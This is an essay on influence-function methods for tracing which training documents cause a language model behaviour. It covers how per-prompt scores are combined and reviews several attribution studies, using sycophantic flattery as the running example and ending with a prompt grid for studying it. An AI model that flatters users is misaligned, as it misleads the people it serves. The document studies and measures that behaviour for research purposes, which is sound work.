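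Actual influence scores have a heavier tail than Gaussian ones. When Grosse and colleagues scanned over 5 million unfiltered training sequences, the top 500 scores followed a power law for most prompts, which means that scores many times larger than the typical one are rare but do occur. Suppose that a near-copy of the lighthouse poem scores 100$s$ on its own prompt, which would almost never happen under a Gaussian. Averaged over 100 prompts, it still scores 1$s$, twice the thematic document's score, and the two are level only after 200 prompts. The tail includes more than surface matches, though. A document with a very strong bearing on the behaviour may be in the tail for every prompt, and would then need few prompts to stand out.

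### Other ways to combine the prompts

Averaging is one of several rules for combining a document's single-prompt scores into one number. Vitel and Chhabra identify two faults in it, compensation and dominance. Compensation occurs when opposite scores cancel. For example, a document that raises flattery of poets by 4 and lowers flattery of founders by 4 averages zero, so it ranks alongside documents that have no effect. Dominance occurs when a few very large scores determine the average. Alternative rules are mostly designed to limit dominance.

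The table shows the results of applying five rules to the three invented documents across all 20 prompts. For the mean of ranks, we assume that on any prompt a score of 0 is higher than the scores of half the corpus, a score of 1 is higher than 70% of them and a score of 3 is higher than 99%.

| Rule | Lexical | Thematic | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw gradients | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of unit-length gradients, if all were equally long | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
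| Mean of ranks, as share of the corpus beaten | 52.5% | 70% | 99% |
| Highest average among four groups of five prompts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Highest score on any one prompt | 10 | 1 | 3 |

**Raw and unit-length gradients.** The first two rules agree only because the example gives all the prompts equally long gradients. In a raw mean, prompts with longer gradients count for more. Lengths can differ greatly in practice, since Yu and colleagues found that gradients shrink in proportion to $1-p$ as predictions become more confident. Suppose 20 prompts have one-token answers and equally long log-odds gradients, and the model is 99% sure of its answer on 19 of them and 50% sure on the last. The last prompt has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.01 each. The last prompt therefore supplies 72% of the total weight, and independent overlap fades only about as much as it would with two equally weighted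 prompts.

Scaling every prompt's gradient to length one before averaging gives each prompt equal weight in the direction of the mean. This is equivalent to dividing each single-prompt score by the length of that prompt's gradient. The result is still an average of scores, but it measures influence on a reweighted mean log-probability instead of the plain mean. However, a prompt may have a short gradient because the model's answer hardly depends on small changes to the parameters. Such a gradient could be mostly noise, which the scaling would amplify.

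Software differs on whether "the mean" is a plain mean of the prompts' gradients or a mean taken after scaling each gradient to length one. In Bergson, the open-source library of Quirke and colleagues, the command that combines prompts takes the plain mean by default, according to the documentation page *Pipeline Concepts*. A separate option scales each gradient first, and the example configuration that Quirke and colleagues print for TrackStar turns this option on. Taking the sum instead of the mean, or scaling the finished average, doesn't change the ranking, because either one multiplies every document's score by the same number. If curvature correction is used, unit-length scaling has to come after it, for both the prompts and the documents, as Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* explains. The combining command stores only the average, so an analyst who wants to try ranks or a maximum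 later has to keep the separate gradients.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method for selecting fine-tuning data that combines averaging with a maximum. The method divides the target examples into subtasks and averages the raw gradients within each one. At several checkpoints, it takes the cosine between each subtask's average and the training example's gradient, adjusted for the optimiser. It then adds up each subtask's cosines across checkpoints, weighted by learning rate, and the training example's final score is its highest total for any subtask. Taking the cosine removes differences in the size of the subtasks' average gradients, which matters because the maximum compares one subtask with another.

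*LESS* uses small groups. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it uses five examples from each of 57 subjects. For TydiQA, which has questions in nine languages, it uses one example per language, so the rule takes the maximum over nine single prompts and averages nothing. With one prompt per group, the lexical match in the three-document example ranks first however many prompts there are. Groups of five lower its score from 10 to 2, and it would fall below the thematic document only if groups had more than ten prompts.

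Xia and colleagues had a good reason to use a maximum, because they wanted training data that would help with any one of the subtasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports this choice for a similar purpose. In its experiment, researchers selected pretraining documents by how close their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) were to those of examples from ten benchmarks. Models trained on documents close to any single example averaged 62.2 on those benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for documents close to many examples and 58.3 when all the examples were averaged into one reference point. The method uses no gradients, and the ten benchmarks should have less in common than 20 requests for flattery. But the result suggests caution about averaging dissimilar prompts, because their average may resemble none of them.

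To take a mean of ranks, the analyst ranks the whole corpus for each prompt and averages each document's positions. An enormous score counts for no more than first place, so lexical matches lose their lead after fewer prompts than under a mean of scores. In the example, the lighthouse brochure outranks the whole corpus on one prompt and half of it on the others. It falls behind the thematic document at the third prompt, compared with the eleventh under a mean of scores. But ranks also discard real differences at the top. In a corpus of 5 million, moving from 1,000th place to first changes the share of documents beaten by only 0.02 percentage points, however large the gap in influence. A document with a huge effect on a quarter of the prompts may therefore rank below one that is slightly above average on all of them.

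Vitel and Chhabra tested rank sums and a voting rule against the mean. They corrupted some of the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the least favourable scores, and retrained. Under their voting rule, each test example gives votes only to the training examples at the bottom of its own ranking. On Mistral 7B, voting mostly raised accuracy for two methods that are sensitive to gradient length and lowered it for cosine similarity. This may be because voting helps chiefly by limiting the effect of long gradients, and cosine similarity already ignores gradient length. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining prompts, because the new rules also combined scores across the model's layers and ignored test examples that the model got wrong. The experiment also tested how well the rules find corrupted examples at the bottom of a ranking,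 which is a different task from finding thematic ones at the top.

Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *ICONS*, compared more rules for selecting training data. They used each rule to select 20% of the data for a model that answers questions about images, then measured how much of the full-data model's performance remained on ten tasks. All the rules start from a training example's average score within each task.

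| Rule for combining the tasks | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 95.8% |
| Highest score on any task | 96.1% |
| Sum of scores | 96.4% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 96.8% |
| Best rank on any task | 97.1% |
| Number of tasks with the example in the top 20% | 98.6% |

Most of these rules differ by less than a percentage point, too little to choose between them. Counting votes has a clearer lead. It favors examples that help with many tasks, which suits someone studying flattery better than favoring examples that help with any one task. Summing the raw scores did hardly better than choosing at random, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in scale. The scores for one task had a standard deviation more than six times that of another, although every gradient had length one before averaging. Scaling gradients to length one therefore doesn't guarantee that groups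 of prompts carry equal weight.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that scores also differ greatly in scale between single test examples, even within one benchmark. They standardise each column of the score table by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Only the division affects an averaged ranking, because subtracting a column's mean shifts every document's score by the same amount. Their selections did better than those of *LESS*, but they also changed how they picked examples from the table, so the improvement can't be attributed to standardising alone.

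No rule in the comparison ranks the thematic document above the generic one, because the generic document scores higher on every prompt. Any other rule under which a higher score on a prompt never lowers a document's rank would also place the generic document at least as high. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs scores from outside the set, such as scores on control prompts, where the generic document would still score 3 but the thematic document would not score 1.

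## Evidence that thematic documents rise when prompts are pooled

A direct test of averaging would rank one corpus for one language model both for each prompt separately and for the average of all prompts, then count the thematic documents near the top of each list. No published study appears to have done this. Several come close, but in most of them the researchers either averaged over prompts without ranking documents for single prompts, or ranked documents for many single prompts without averaging.

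Kowal and colleagues may have compared single-prompt and averaged measurements on a small scale. They fine-tuned models on data in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, had a judge model rate the fine-tuned model's replies for a trait such as evil, and averaged the gradients of the K highest-rated replies. K = 1 is a single-prompt measurement, and K = 5 averages over only five replies. They report "little difference" between top-1 and top-5, but those terms could instead refer to the number of training examples, and the appendix they cite for the full results does not contain the comparison.

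Paulo and colleagues compared larger sets of prompts. When they built the measurement from half of their 44 questions, removing the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retraining gave the same pattern of results as with the full set. This fits the expectation that extra prompts add little beyond about 20, but they did not test the measurement with only one prompt.

### Animal welfare prompts and Wikipedia edits

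Brazilek and colleagues studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The researchers wanted to know whether these passages influence a language model on animal welfare in particular.

The researchers wrote 80 welfare prompts, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?" and "Supermarket E cage free eggs" (the paper replaces the real names). The 90 control prompts name the same companies and people but ask about other things, such as "How many stores does Supermarket D have?" A company's name, or a passage's length or writing quality, should help the passage rank highly on both sets, so these are unlikely to explain why a passage ranks highly only on the welfare prompts.

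For the first experiment, the researchers found 31 pages with both a distinct welfare section and a section of similar length on another topic, such as the company's history. These pages gave 36 pairs, or 72 sections. Both sections in a pair come from the same page, so a match on the company's name should not favour either one much. The researchers then used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 sections for each prompt.

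| Part of the ranking | Welfare sections, 80 welfare prompts | Welfare sections, 90 general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

Half of the sections are about welfare, so a random ranking would give 50%. The figures for the general prompts are statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

These percentages are averages over many single-prompt rankings, and the experiment included no ranking for the averaged measurement. Welfare sections held a majority of the top five for 64 of the 80 welfare prompts, compared with about 40 expected by chance. Most single-prompt rankings therefore already favoured the welfare sections, so averaging had limited room to improve the rankings.

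In the second experiment, the researchers did pool the prompts. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 welfare passages and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Using MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, they scored each passage on all 80 welfare prompts together and then on all 90 general prompts. They repeated this with five random orderings of the training data. On the welfare prompts, the ten most influential passages were all welfare passages in every run. A random ranking would put welfare passages in all ten top places less than once in a thousand tries. On the general prompts, four to six of the top ten were welfare passages, which is about what chance would give.

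The rise from 68% of the top five to all of the top ten may not be due to pooling alone, because the researchers also changed the method, the model and the control documents. MAGIC predicts the effects of retraining far better than TrackStar does, and in Brazilek and colleagues' own checks it put the effects of leaving out subsets of the data in exactly the right order. A more accurate method could show a real difference between two groups of documents more clearly, even without pooling. The model was also smaller and had just been fine-tuned on the passages being ranked.

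Changing the control documents made the task easier. With TrackStar, a welfare section about Supermarket D was ranked against another section about the same supermarket. With MAGIC, it was ranked against random passages that usually had nothing to do with supermarkets or animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues chose unrelated text because sections from the same pages would have shared names and some subject matter with the welfare passages.

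A fairer comparison would not require computing new gradients. An averaged score is the mean of the single-prompt scores, so the researchers could average their existing TrackStar scores over the 80 welfare prompts and check whether welfare sections fill more than 68% of the top five places.

The pooled result for the general prompts is more informative about name matches. The welfare passages name the companies in those prompts and the random passages mostly don't, yet the welfare passages did no better than chance in the top ten. This is the expected effect of averaging, since a passage about Supermarket D matches the company name in only a few of the 90 prompts. The welfare passages still had a slightly higher mean score than the random passages. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five runs, but it was 6 to 30 times smaller than on the welfare prompts. Without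 MAGIC rankings for single prompts, though, there is no way to tell whether name matches were prominent before averaging.

The study also concerns a subject, animal welfare, rather than a disposition such as flattery. Seven of the ten example welfare prompts in the paper's appendix contain the words "animal welfare", so welfare passages share a subject with all the prompts and a phrase with many of them. Averaging preserves both kinds of overlap. Brazilek and colleagues did not report a BM25 ranking, which would have shown how well a word search performs on its own. They measured the model's loss on the prompts, which reflects how well the model predicts text about animal welfare, and they say they did not measure what a chatbot would say.

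The welfare passages that often reached the top ten contained concrete, dated details. One, which was in the top ten in four of the five runs, describes a restaurant group's commitment to stop using eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's criticism of its slow progress. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position seldom ranked near the top. This could mean that the pooled ranking depends on more than the subject, but detailed passages may also contain more animal welfare vocabulary.

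### Which prompts have a ranking in common

Averaging can bring up a shared theme only if the prompts' separate rankings have something in common. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) measured how much such rankings share. The study took 5 million passages from the pretraining data of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to score every passage for each model on 40 reasoning prompts and 40 factual prompts.

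The reasoning prompts were problems in two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The factual prompts were questions such as which mountain is the tallest in the world. The researchers measured influence on the model's whole answer, including any written steps. For every pair of prompts, they then calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores.

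Ruis and colleagues did not average the scores, but their correlations allow a prediction. Suppose each prompt's scores are the sum of a part common to all the prompts and an independent part, and that the scores vary equally for every prompt. The average correlation $r$ is then the common part's share of the variance for one prompt. For an average over $n$ prompts, the share rises to

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/n}.$$

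The last column of the table applies this to 20 prompts.

| Prompts | Model | Average correlation | Predicted common share after averaging 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7B | 0.32 | 90% |
| Linear equations | 35B | 0.16 | 79% |
| Factual questions | 7B | 0.06 | 56% |
| Factual questions | 35B | 0.03 | 38% |

About a third of the variation in scores for a single slope prompt is shared with the other slope prompts, so averaging 20 of them should leave mostly the shared part. The factual prompts have much less in common, and some of what they share is probably style. The highest correlation between two factual prompts for the 7B model was 0.63, for a question about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the name for a housefly larva. Their answers have almost the same form, a short sentence that repeats the question and puts the answer in quotation marks.

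A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic prompts. A pest-control company's page about houseflies ranked sixth for the question about larvae and never reached the top ten for any other prompt. If both documents had the same high score where they ranked well and scores near zero elsewhere, averaging over 20 prompts would leave the worksheet with more than half of that score and the housefly page with about a twentieth.

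The top-100 lists for the 20 slope prompts also share individual documents. For the 35B model, eight documents that give the formula for a slope, or code to calculate it, fill 51 places in these lists, an average of about six each. For the 7B model, 18 such documents fill 38 places, an average of about two each. These documents are about slopes and also show how to calculate them, so topical overlap and thematic relevance coincide here too.

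To test whether the slope prompts shared more than their wording, Ruis and colleagues wrote control prompts that look similar but require no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For the 7B model, the scores for that prompt correlated with those for the slope prompts at 0.05 on average. This result comes from a single control prompt, but it suggests that the words "slope" and "line" explain little of the 0.32 correlation among the slope prompts themselves.

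The layout of the answers explains more. Scores for two slope answers from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.55 for two answers from the 7B model that used the same method but different line breaks, although the comparison is imperfect because the models differ. It was 0.38 even for two control prompts, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, whose answers had the same form but required no reasoning. Averaging over slope prompts would therefore favour documents that resemble the answers in layout as well as documents that teach the calculation.

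For linear equations, superficial similarity may account for most of the agreement. Ruis and colleagues set a threshold at the highest correlation between a prompt from the task and any prompt outside the reasoning tasks. For the 35B model, only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear-equation prompts exceeded it, compared with 138 of the 190 pairs of slope prompts. The 79% in the table is therefore not a reliable measure of the share that comes from knowledge of how to solve equations.

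The correlations also cover all 5 million passages, so they do not determine which kinds of passages would rank in the top 20. Influence scores have heavy tails, so a few passages with extreme scores on a single prompt could still rank at the top, even if the part of the scores that prompts share dominates the average overall.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the 7B and 35B models on the 36 prompts they shared. The two models' scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of just 0.02. Changing the model can thus change a ranking almost completely, so the switch from an 8B to a 1B model in the animal welfare study is a serious complication.

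### Grammar pairs with shared structure and few shared words

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* averaged over many more prompts and checked the result by retraining. The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on a measurement averaged over 307 to 462 pairs of correct and faulty sentences. One pair is "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence ending in "itself".

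The researchers set aside the sentences that directly show the phenomenon and examined the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences among the rest. By BM25 score, these sentences had 1.15 to 1.33 times as much word overlap with the test pairs as random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The difference in structure was much larger. In the 11 phenomena that allowed a comparison, the high-ranked sentences met the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. One high-ranked sentence for the pair above, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a reflexive verb with a subject but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence difficult.

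Removing the 60,000 sentences and retraining lowered accuracy on unseen pairs more than removing the random sentences did, for every phenomenon and in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 best BM25 matches also lowered accuracy less, so the pooled ranking had found something a word search missed. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was specific to the phenomenon.

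This is good evidence that a ranking averaged over hundreds of prompts can identify influential documents that share few words with those prompts, but weaker evidence that averaging was the cause. The measurement compares two sentences that differ by a word or so, which cancels most of their vocabulary before any averaging. The researchers had also removed the direct examples, which usually shared more words with the test pairs, and they did not rank sentences for individual pairs.

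Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences for single pairs. Sentences with the tested property scored higher on average in most cases, but their share of the top ten varied widely across points of grammar. That study used different models and counted direct examples, so it can't supply the missing single-prompt comparison.

### Whole benchmarks and regions of the pretraining corpus

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, averaged over documents as well as prompts. They studied OLMo3-7B, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma3, is public. Classifiers sorted the corpus's web pages and scanned documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as customer support. The researchers sampled about 10,000 documents from each group, 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar.

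The prompts were questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers used SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, which asks about scientific problems, as tests of reasoning. They used the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU as tests of knowledge. A group's score on a benchmark is the mean over the group's sampled documents and the benchmark's questions. The researchers then standardised the scores for each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across groups.

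Literature and the topic of social life both had positive average scores for SocialIQA and negative ones for the other three benchmarks. For those other benchmarks, documentation was the most influential format. Matlin and colleagues suggest that social reasoning draws on literary and narrative text. This connection would be thematic, since stories show people reacting to one another even when their situations differ from the one in a test question.

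However, the group with the highest score for SocialIQA, at 16.0, is literature in the customer-support format. This group presumably contains documents like booksellers' help pages and few novels. It adds about 0.67 to literature's average over the 24 formats, and the creative-writing format was close to neutral. Readers may therefore infer more storytelling from the label "literature" than the influential documents contain.

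Matlin and colleagues argue that the difference between benchmarks doesn't depend on one group, because SocialIQA's scores across all 576 groups correlate at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark. But one group's standardised score of 16.0 for SocialIQA has a large effect on that correlation. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this group contributes 256, or 44%. The same group scores −7.31 for the social-science part of MMLU, which by itself lowers the correlation between the two benchmarks by 0.20.

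Group averages are also weak evidence of which documents rank highest. If three documents in a group of 10,000 match one test question word for word, their scores will hardly affect the group's mean, even if the researchers use only that question. A thematic pattern in the group scores could therefore come from averaging over documents rather than over prompts.

Matlin and colleagues' unlearning test depends more on the scores of individual documents. Unlearning trains a model further to make it forget chosen documents, which takes much less compute than retraining without them. For each topic, the researchers made one copy of the model forget the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and another copy forget random documents from the same topic. If the scores are informative, the first copy should lose more accuracy on the benchmark. Because both sets come from the same topic,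 a general connection between literature and social reasoning could not produce a difference.

| Benchmark | Effect of forgetting high-scoring documents, compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Clearly larger loss of accuracy |
| MMLU, STEM | Larger loss on one statistical test but not on another |
| MMLU, social sciences | No significant difference |
| ARC-Challenge | Slightly smaller loss, by the median |

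The pooled scores clearly passed the test on one benchmark out of four. One possible reason for the weak results is that the prompt gradients came from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo3, while the researchers applied unlearning to the base model. They also did not make a model unlearn the top documents for a single question, so even the SocialIQA result can't show whether averaging over questions improved the choice of documents.

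## Choosing prompts so that only the behaviour is shared

An average over prompts keeps whatever the prompts have in common, which is usually more than the behaviour. Someone who writes 100 requests for flattery will probably vary only the subject, from poems to business plans. Every prompt may then include the question "What do you think of my ...?" and every reply may be one warm paragraph. Averaging removes the effect of the subject, but documents that resemble the question or consist of one warm paragraph keep their scores. In a sign of this problem, Ruis and colleagues found correlated rankings for prompts that required no reasoning but whose answers had the same layout.

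### The same questions in seven answer formats

Benchmarks usually test a task in a single format. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple-choice, so it is hard to tell whether two questions have similar gradients because both require factual knowledge or because both are answered with a letter. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues wrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats each. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer programs.

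| Class of format | Formats | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No | True |
| Choice of four | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d | B |
| Structured text | JSON, a notation for data | {"answer": "Paris"} |

This gave them 35 datasets of 64 examples each. For every example, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back so that shared answer tokens wouldn't drive the similarity. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs of examples, with one example from each dataset.

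Noise in the individual gradients pulls this mean towards zero, and more so for some datasets than others. The researchers corrected for it by dividing by the coherence of the two datasets:

$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\text{mean cosine between } A \text{ and } B}{\sqrt{k_A\,k_B}}$$

Here $k_A$ is the mean cosine between different examples within dataset $A$. If both datasets have a coherence of 0.1 and the mean cosine between them is 0.04, the corrected cosine is 0.4. The corrected cosine estimates how closely the two datasets' average gradients would align if each dataset had unlimited examples. In effect, it compares two prompt-averaged measurements.

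Pairs of datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected cosine near 0.4, while pairs with the same questions in different classes of format had one near 0. The latter is no higher than for the 280 pairs that shared neither task nor class, whose mean was −0.001 and maximum 0.03. An average over trivia questions with letter answers is therefore more similar to an average over mathematics questions with letter answers than to an average over the same trivia questions in JSON. Shared answer symbols can't fully explain the similarity within a class, because the same-class comparisons include pairs with different symbols, such as A–D and 1–4.

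The ordering held at ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo and ten of Pythia, two families of open models, and through OLMo's later training stages. It also held for OLMo models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and for models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

This is a severe test, though, because an answer of "B" or "True" contains nothing about Paris or arithmetic, so the gradient can reflect little except format. A paragraph of flattery can contain much more content, and its format may matter less. Kim and colleagues studied only supervised question-answering examples in English, and they compared gradients without correcting for curvature. They distinguish their result from studies of how pretraining documents influence a model's own answers, the kind of study in which Grosse and colleagues found their abstract matches. A cosine of 0.4 is well below 1, so the task still matters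 among datasets with the same format.

### Why more prompts do not remove a shared format

The average of $n$ gradients of length one has a squared length of $k + (1-k)/n$, where $k$ is their coherence. With $k = 0.1$ and $n = 64$, the squared length is 0.114. The shared part contributes 0.1 out of this 0.114, or 88%, even though any two of the gradients are nearly perpendicular. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the same effect in training, where the loss falls $m$ times faster if $m$ examples have identical gradients than if their gradients are perpendicular.

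Much of that shared part may come from the format of the replies. Suppose two flattery prompts have a cosine of 0.10 if their replies have the same format and 0.02 if the formats differ. The 0.02 comes from what all the prompts share, including the flattery, and the other 0.08 comes from the format. If different formats have unrelated gradients, spreading the prompts evenly over $m$ formats divides the 0.08 by $m$. The table gives each part's share of the squared length.

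| Prompts | Formats | Shared by all prompts | Format | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 17% | 70% | 13% |
| 600 | 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 60 | 6 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| 600 | 6 | 57% | 38% | 4% |

Rewriting the original 60 prompts in six formats more than doubles the useful share, while writing ten times as many prompts in one format raises it by only 3 percentage points.

### Answer formats in the LESS selections

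Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS, their method for selecting fine-tuning data, goes beyond surface cues to find examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target. For one target, a Bengali question about a passage, BM25 returned Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English example of the same task. This is evidence that LESS was not matching by language, but the English example probably resembles the target in answer format as well as in reasoning.

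Kim and colleagues checked the selections that the LESS researchers released. LESS picked 13,533 examples for each target from a pool of about 270,000. Kim and colleagues sorted the examples by answer format using simple rules, which matched hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. The last column below is each format's share of the pool multiplied by how over-represented it was.

| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Share of selection |
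|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | About 3% |
| BBH, hard reasoning problems | Chain of thought (written-out reasoning) | 3.2% | 2.4 times | About 8% |
| TydiQA, questions about passages | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | About 48% |

Each target's selection favoured the target's own format, and the pattern was stable across three random seeds. But letter answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection. A preference for short answers affected many more examples. Long answers made up two thirds of the pool but only about 14% of the selection, or 0.2 times their usual share. The result for BBH also depends on the labelling rules, and falls to 1.7 times if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought source counts as chain of thought.

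In this pool, unlike in the 35 constructed datasets, format and content may again go together. An example with a letter answer is often an exam question, so LESS could have chosen it for its format or its content. Training on LESS's selections gave scores 2 to 5 points higher than training on random ones, and some of that gain may come from practice with the benchmark's answer format. Kim and colleagues accept that the gains are real but dispute that the gradients identify reasoning skills.

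### Instructions that every prompt repeats

The wording of the instruction can also change a ranking, even if the question and answer stay the same. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the target examples for each of five benchmarks. For school mathematics, one version starts with "Solve the math problem below" and another with "Work through the problem and give the answer". They ran LESS on each version and compared the top 5% of training examples.

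Their measure of overlap is the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. It averaged 48% for LLaMA-2-7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B, with a low of 13% for mathematics with Qwen3-4B. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 2.6%, so the rankings still partly agreed, but at 13%, two selections share less than a quarter of their examples. LESS averages over the target examples in each subtask, which does not remove the effect of a template that they all share.

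When every prompt repeats the same instruction, documents about the instruction itself can rank highly. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models nearly 5,000 questions and, after each answer, used one fixed prompt to ask for the probability that the answer was correct. They then used BM25 to retrieve content documents, which resembled the question and answer, and confidence documents, which resembled the confidence prompt and the stated probability. They retrieved ten of each from the pretraining data and ten of each from the post-training data, and compared the gradient similarity of every content document with that of every confidence document.

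| Model | Content wins per loss | Share of comparisons in which the content document scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

Some of the high-scoring documents had nothing to do with the question and contained surface cues such as the word "confidence". The researchers suggest that OLMo2-13B may have learned to imitate expressions of certainty without learning when certainty is justified.

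The study gives only weak support for that conclusion. When the researchers left the stated probability out of the measurement, the figure for OLMo2-13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that the scores depend mostly on the surrounding text, including the fixed request. They computed gradients only for the word embeddings, where shared words probably have a large effect, and BM25 had already limited the candidates to documents with similar wording. The study is better evidence that a fixed request can attract documents that share its vocabulary. The researchers did not average the gradients over questions. Doing so would probably favour the confidence documents further, because the request stays the same across different questions.

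### When the format is part of the behaviour

Varying the format helps if the format is incidental, but sometimes a model learns a skill only in the format of its training examples. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, trained models on six tasks, each in four answer formats, and tested every trained model in all four. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, training with the answer as bare text raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and hardly raised it in the other three. Across four sets of runs, 70 combinations of task and format gained at least 10 points in the trained format, and in 20 of them less than a fifth of the gain carried over to other formats.

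Gan and colleagues also averaged gradients over the four formats, for 12 tasks, and examined what the averaging removed. In all three models they tested, the removed part matched the correct task better than any of the other 11, for every group of uncorrupted examples. So averaging over formats discards some information about the task too. Shuffling the labels barely weakened the match, so that information has little to do with whether the answers are right.

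Flattery could depend on format in the same way. A model might flatter in chatty paragraphs because of chatty training examples, yet stay blunt when a user asks for a mark out of ten. Averaging over both formats would lower the scores of the documents that cause the flattery in paragraphs. An analyst who cares mainly about conversation could give more weight to prompts that ask for paragraphs, but more of the top-ranked documents would then probably be ones that merely look like conversation.

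### Fixed answers or the model's own

The analyst also has to decide whether to measure fixed answers or the model's own. Fixed answers let the analyst fully control length and format, but the model might never produce them. The model's own answers are real examples of its behaviour, but they often have the same opening, length and layout.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, show how much the answer text affects influence rankings. They tested 988 fine-tuning examples on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. When they paraphrased both the prompt and the answer, gradient similarity identified the original example among five candidates 99.3% of the time. When they kept the paraphrased prompt but let the model write a new answer, this fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The rankings for the model's own answers may still be right, since other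 examples may have shaped those answers more. But a ranking for fixed answers can't replace one based on what the model writes.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fixed answers to study abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They measured the mean log-probability per token of an abstaining reply, averaged over 300 questions. One question was how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. Among the influential fine-tuning examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. This request is on a different subject but also has no reliable answer. However, the example's answer and the measured reply both begin with "I cannot provide", so the shared phrase may also have raised the example's score.

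The choice of questions also affected the scope of the result. Most of the 300 questions either had no known answer or rested on a false premise. Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers in influential examples as abstentions and retrained the model. Abstention then rose most on those two kinds of question and much less on subjective or underspecified ones. A set of flattery prompts that covers only creative work could likewise miss documents that teach a model to flatter people about their opinions.

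A reasonable compromise is to request a particular format in each prompt, sample several of the model's own replies and keep the flattering ones. A second model can grade the replies, as in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), where a judge model scored them from 0 to 100 for sycophancy, the usual research term for flattery and undue agreement. Fixed replies can be used for prompts where the model doesn't flatter.

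### A small prompt grid for flattery

The grid below crosses four kinds of work with four reply formats. Each cell gives the wording of the user's message, and each wording appears once in every row and column.

| Work | One-sentence verdict | Paragraph | Bulleted list | Mark out of ten with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy poem | Casual question | Formal request | Confident claim | A friend's work |
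| Weak business plan | Formal request | Confident claim | A friend's work | Casual question |
| Muddled history essay | Confident claim | A friend's work | Casual question | Formal request |
| Inefficient program | A friend's work | Casual question | Formal request | Confident claim |

In the first cell of the third row, for example, a student says the essay is the best in the class and asks for a one-sentence verdict. The flattering reply calls it a brilliant piece of history. In the next cell, the user shares a friend's essay and the reply praises it in a paragraph.

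Four different works per cell give 64 prompts, 16 in each format. In each cell, two of the four replies should be short for their format and two long, so that length varies within each format too. The replies should also vary their adjectives, because if all 64 contain "brilliant", documents that use the word will get a higher influence score from every prompt.

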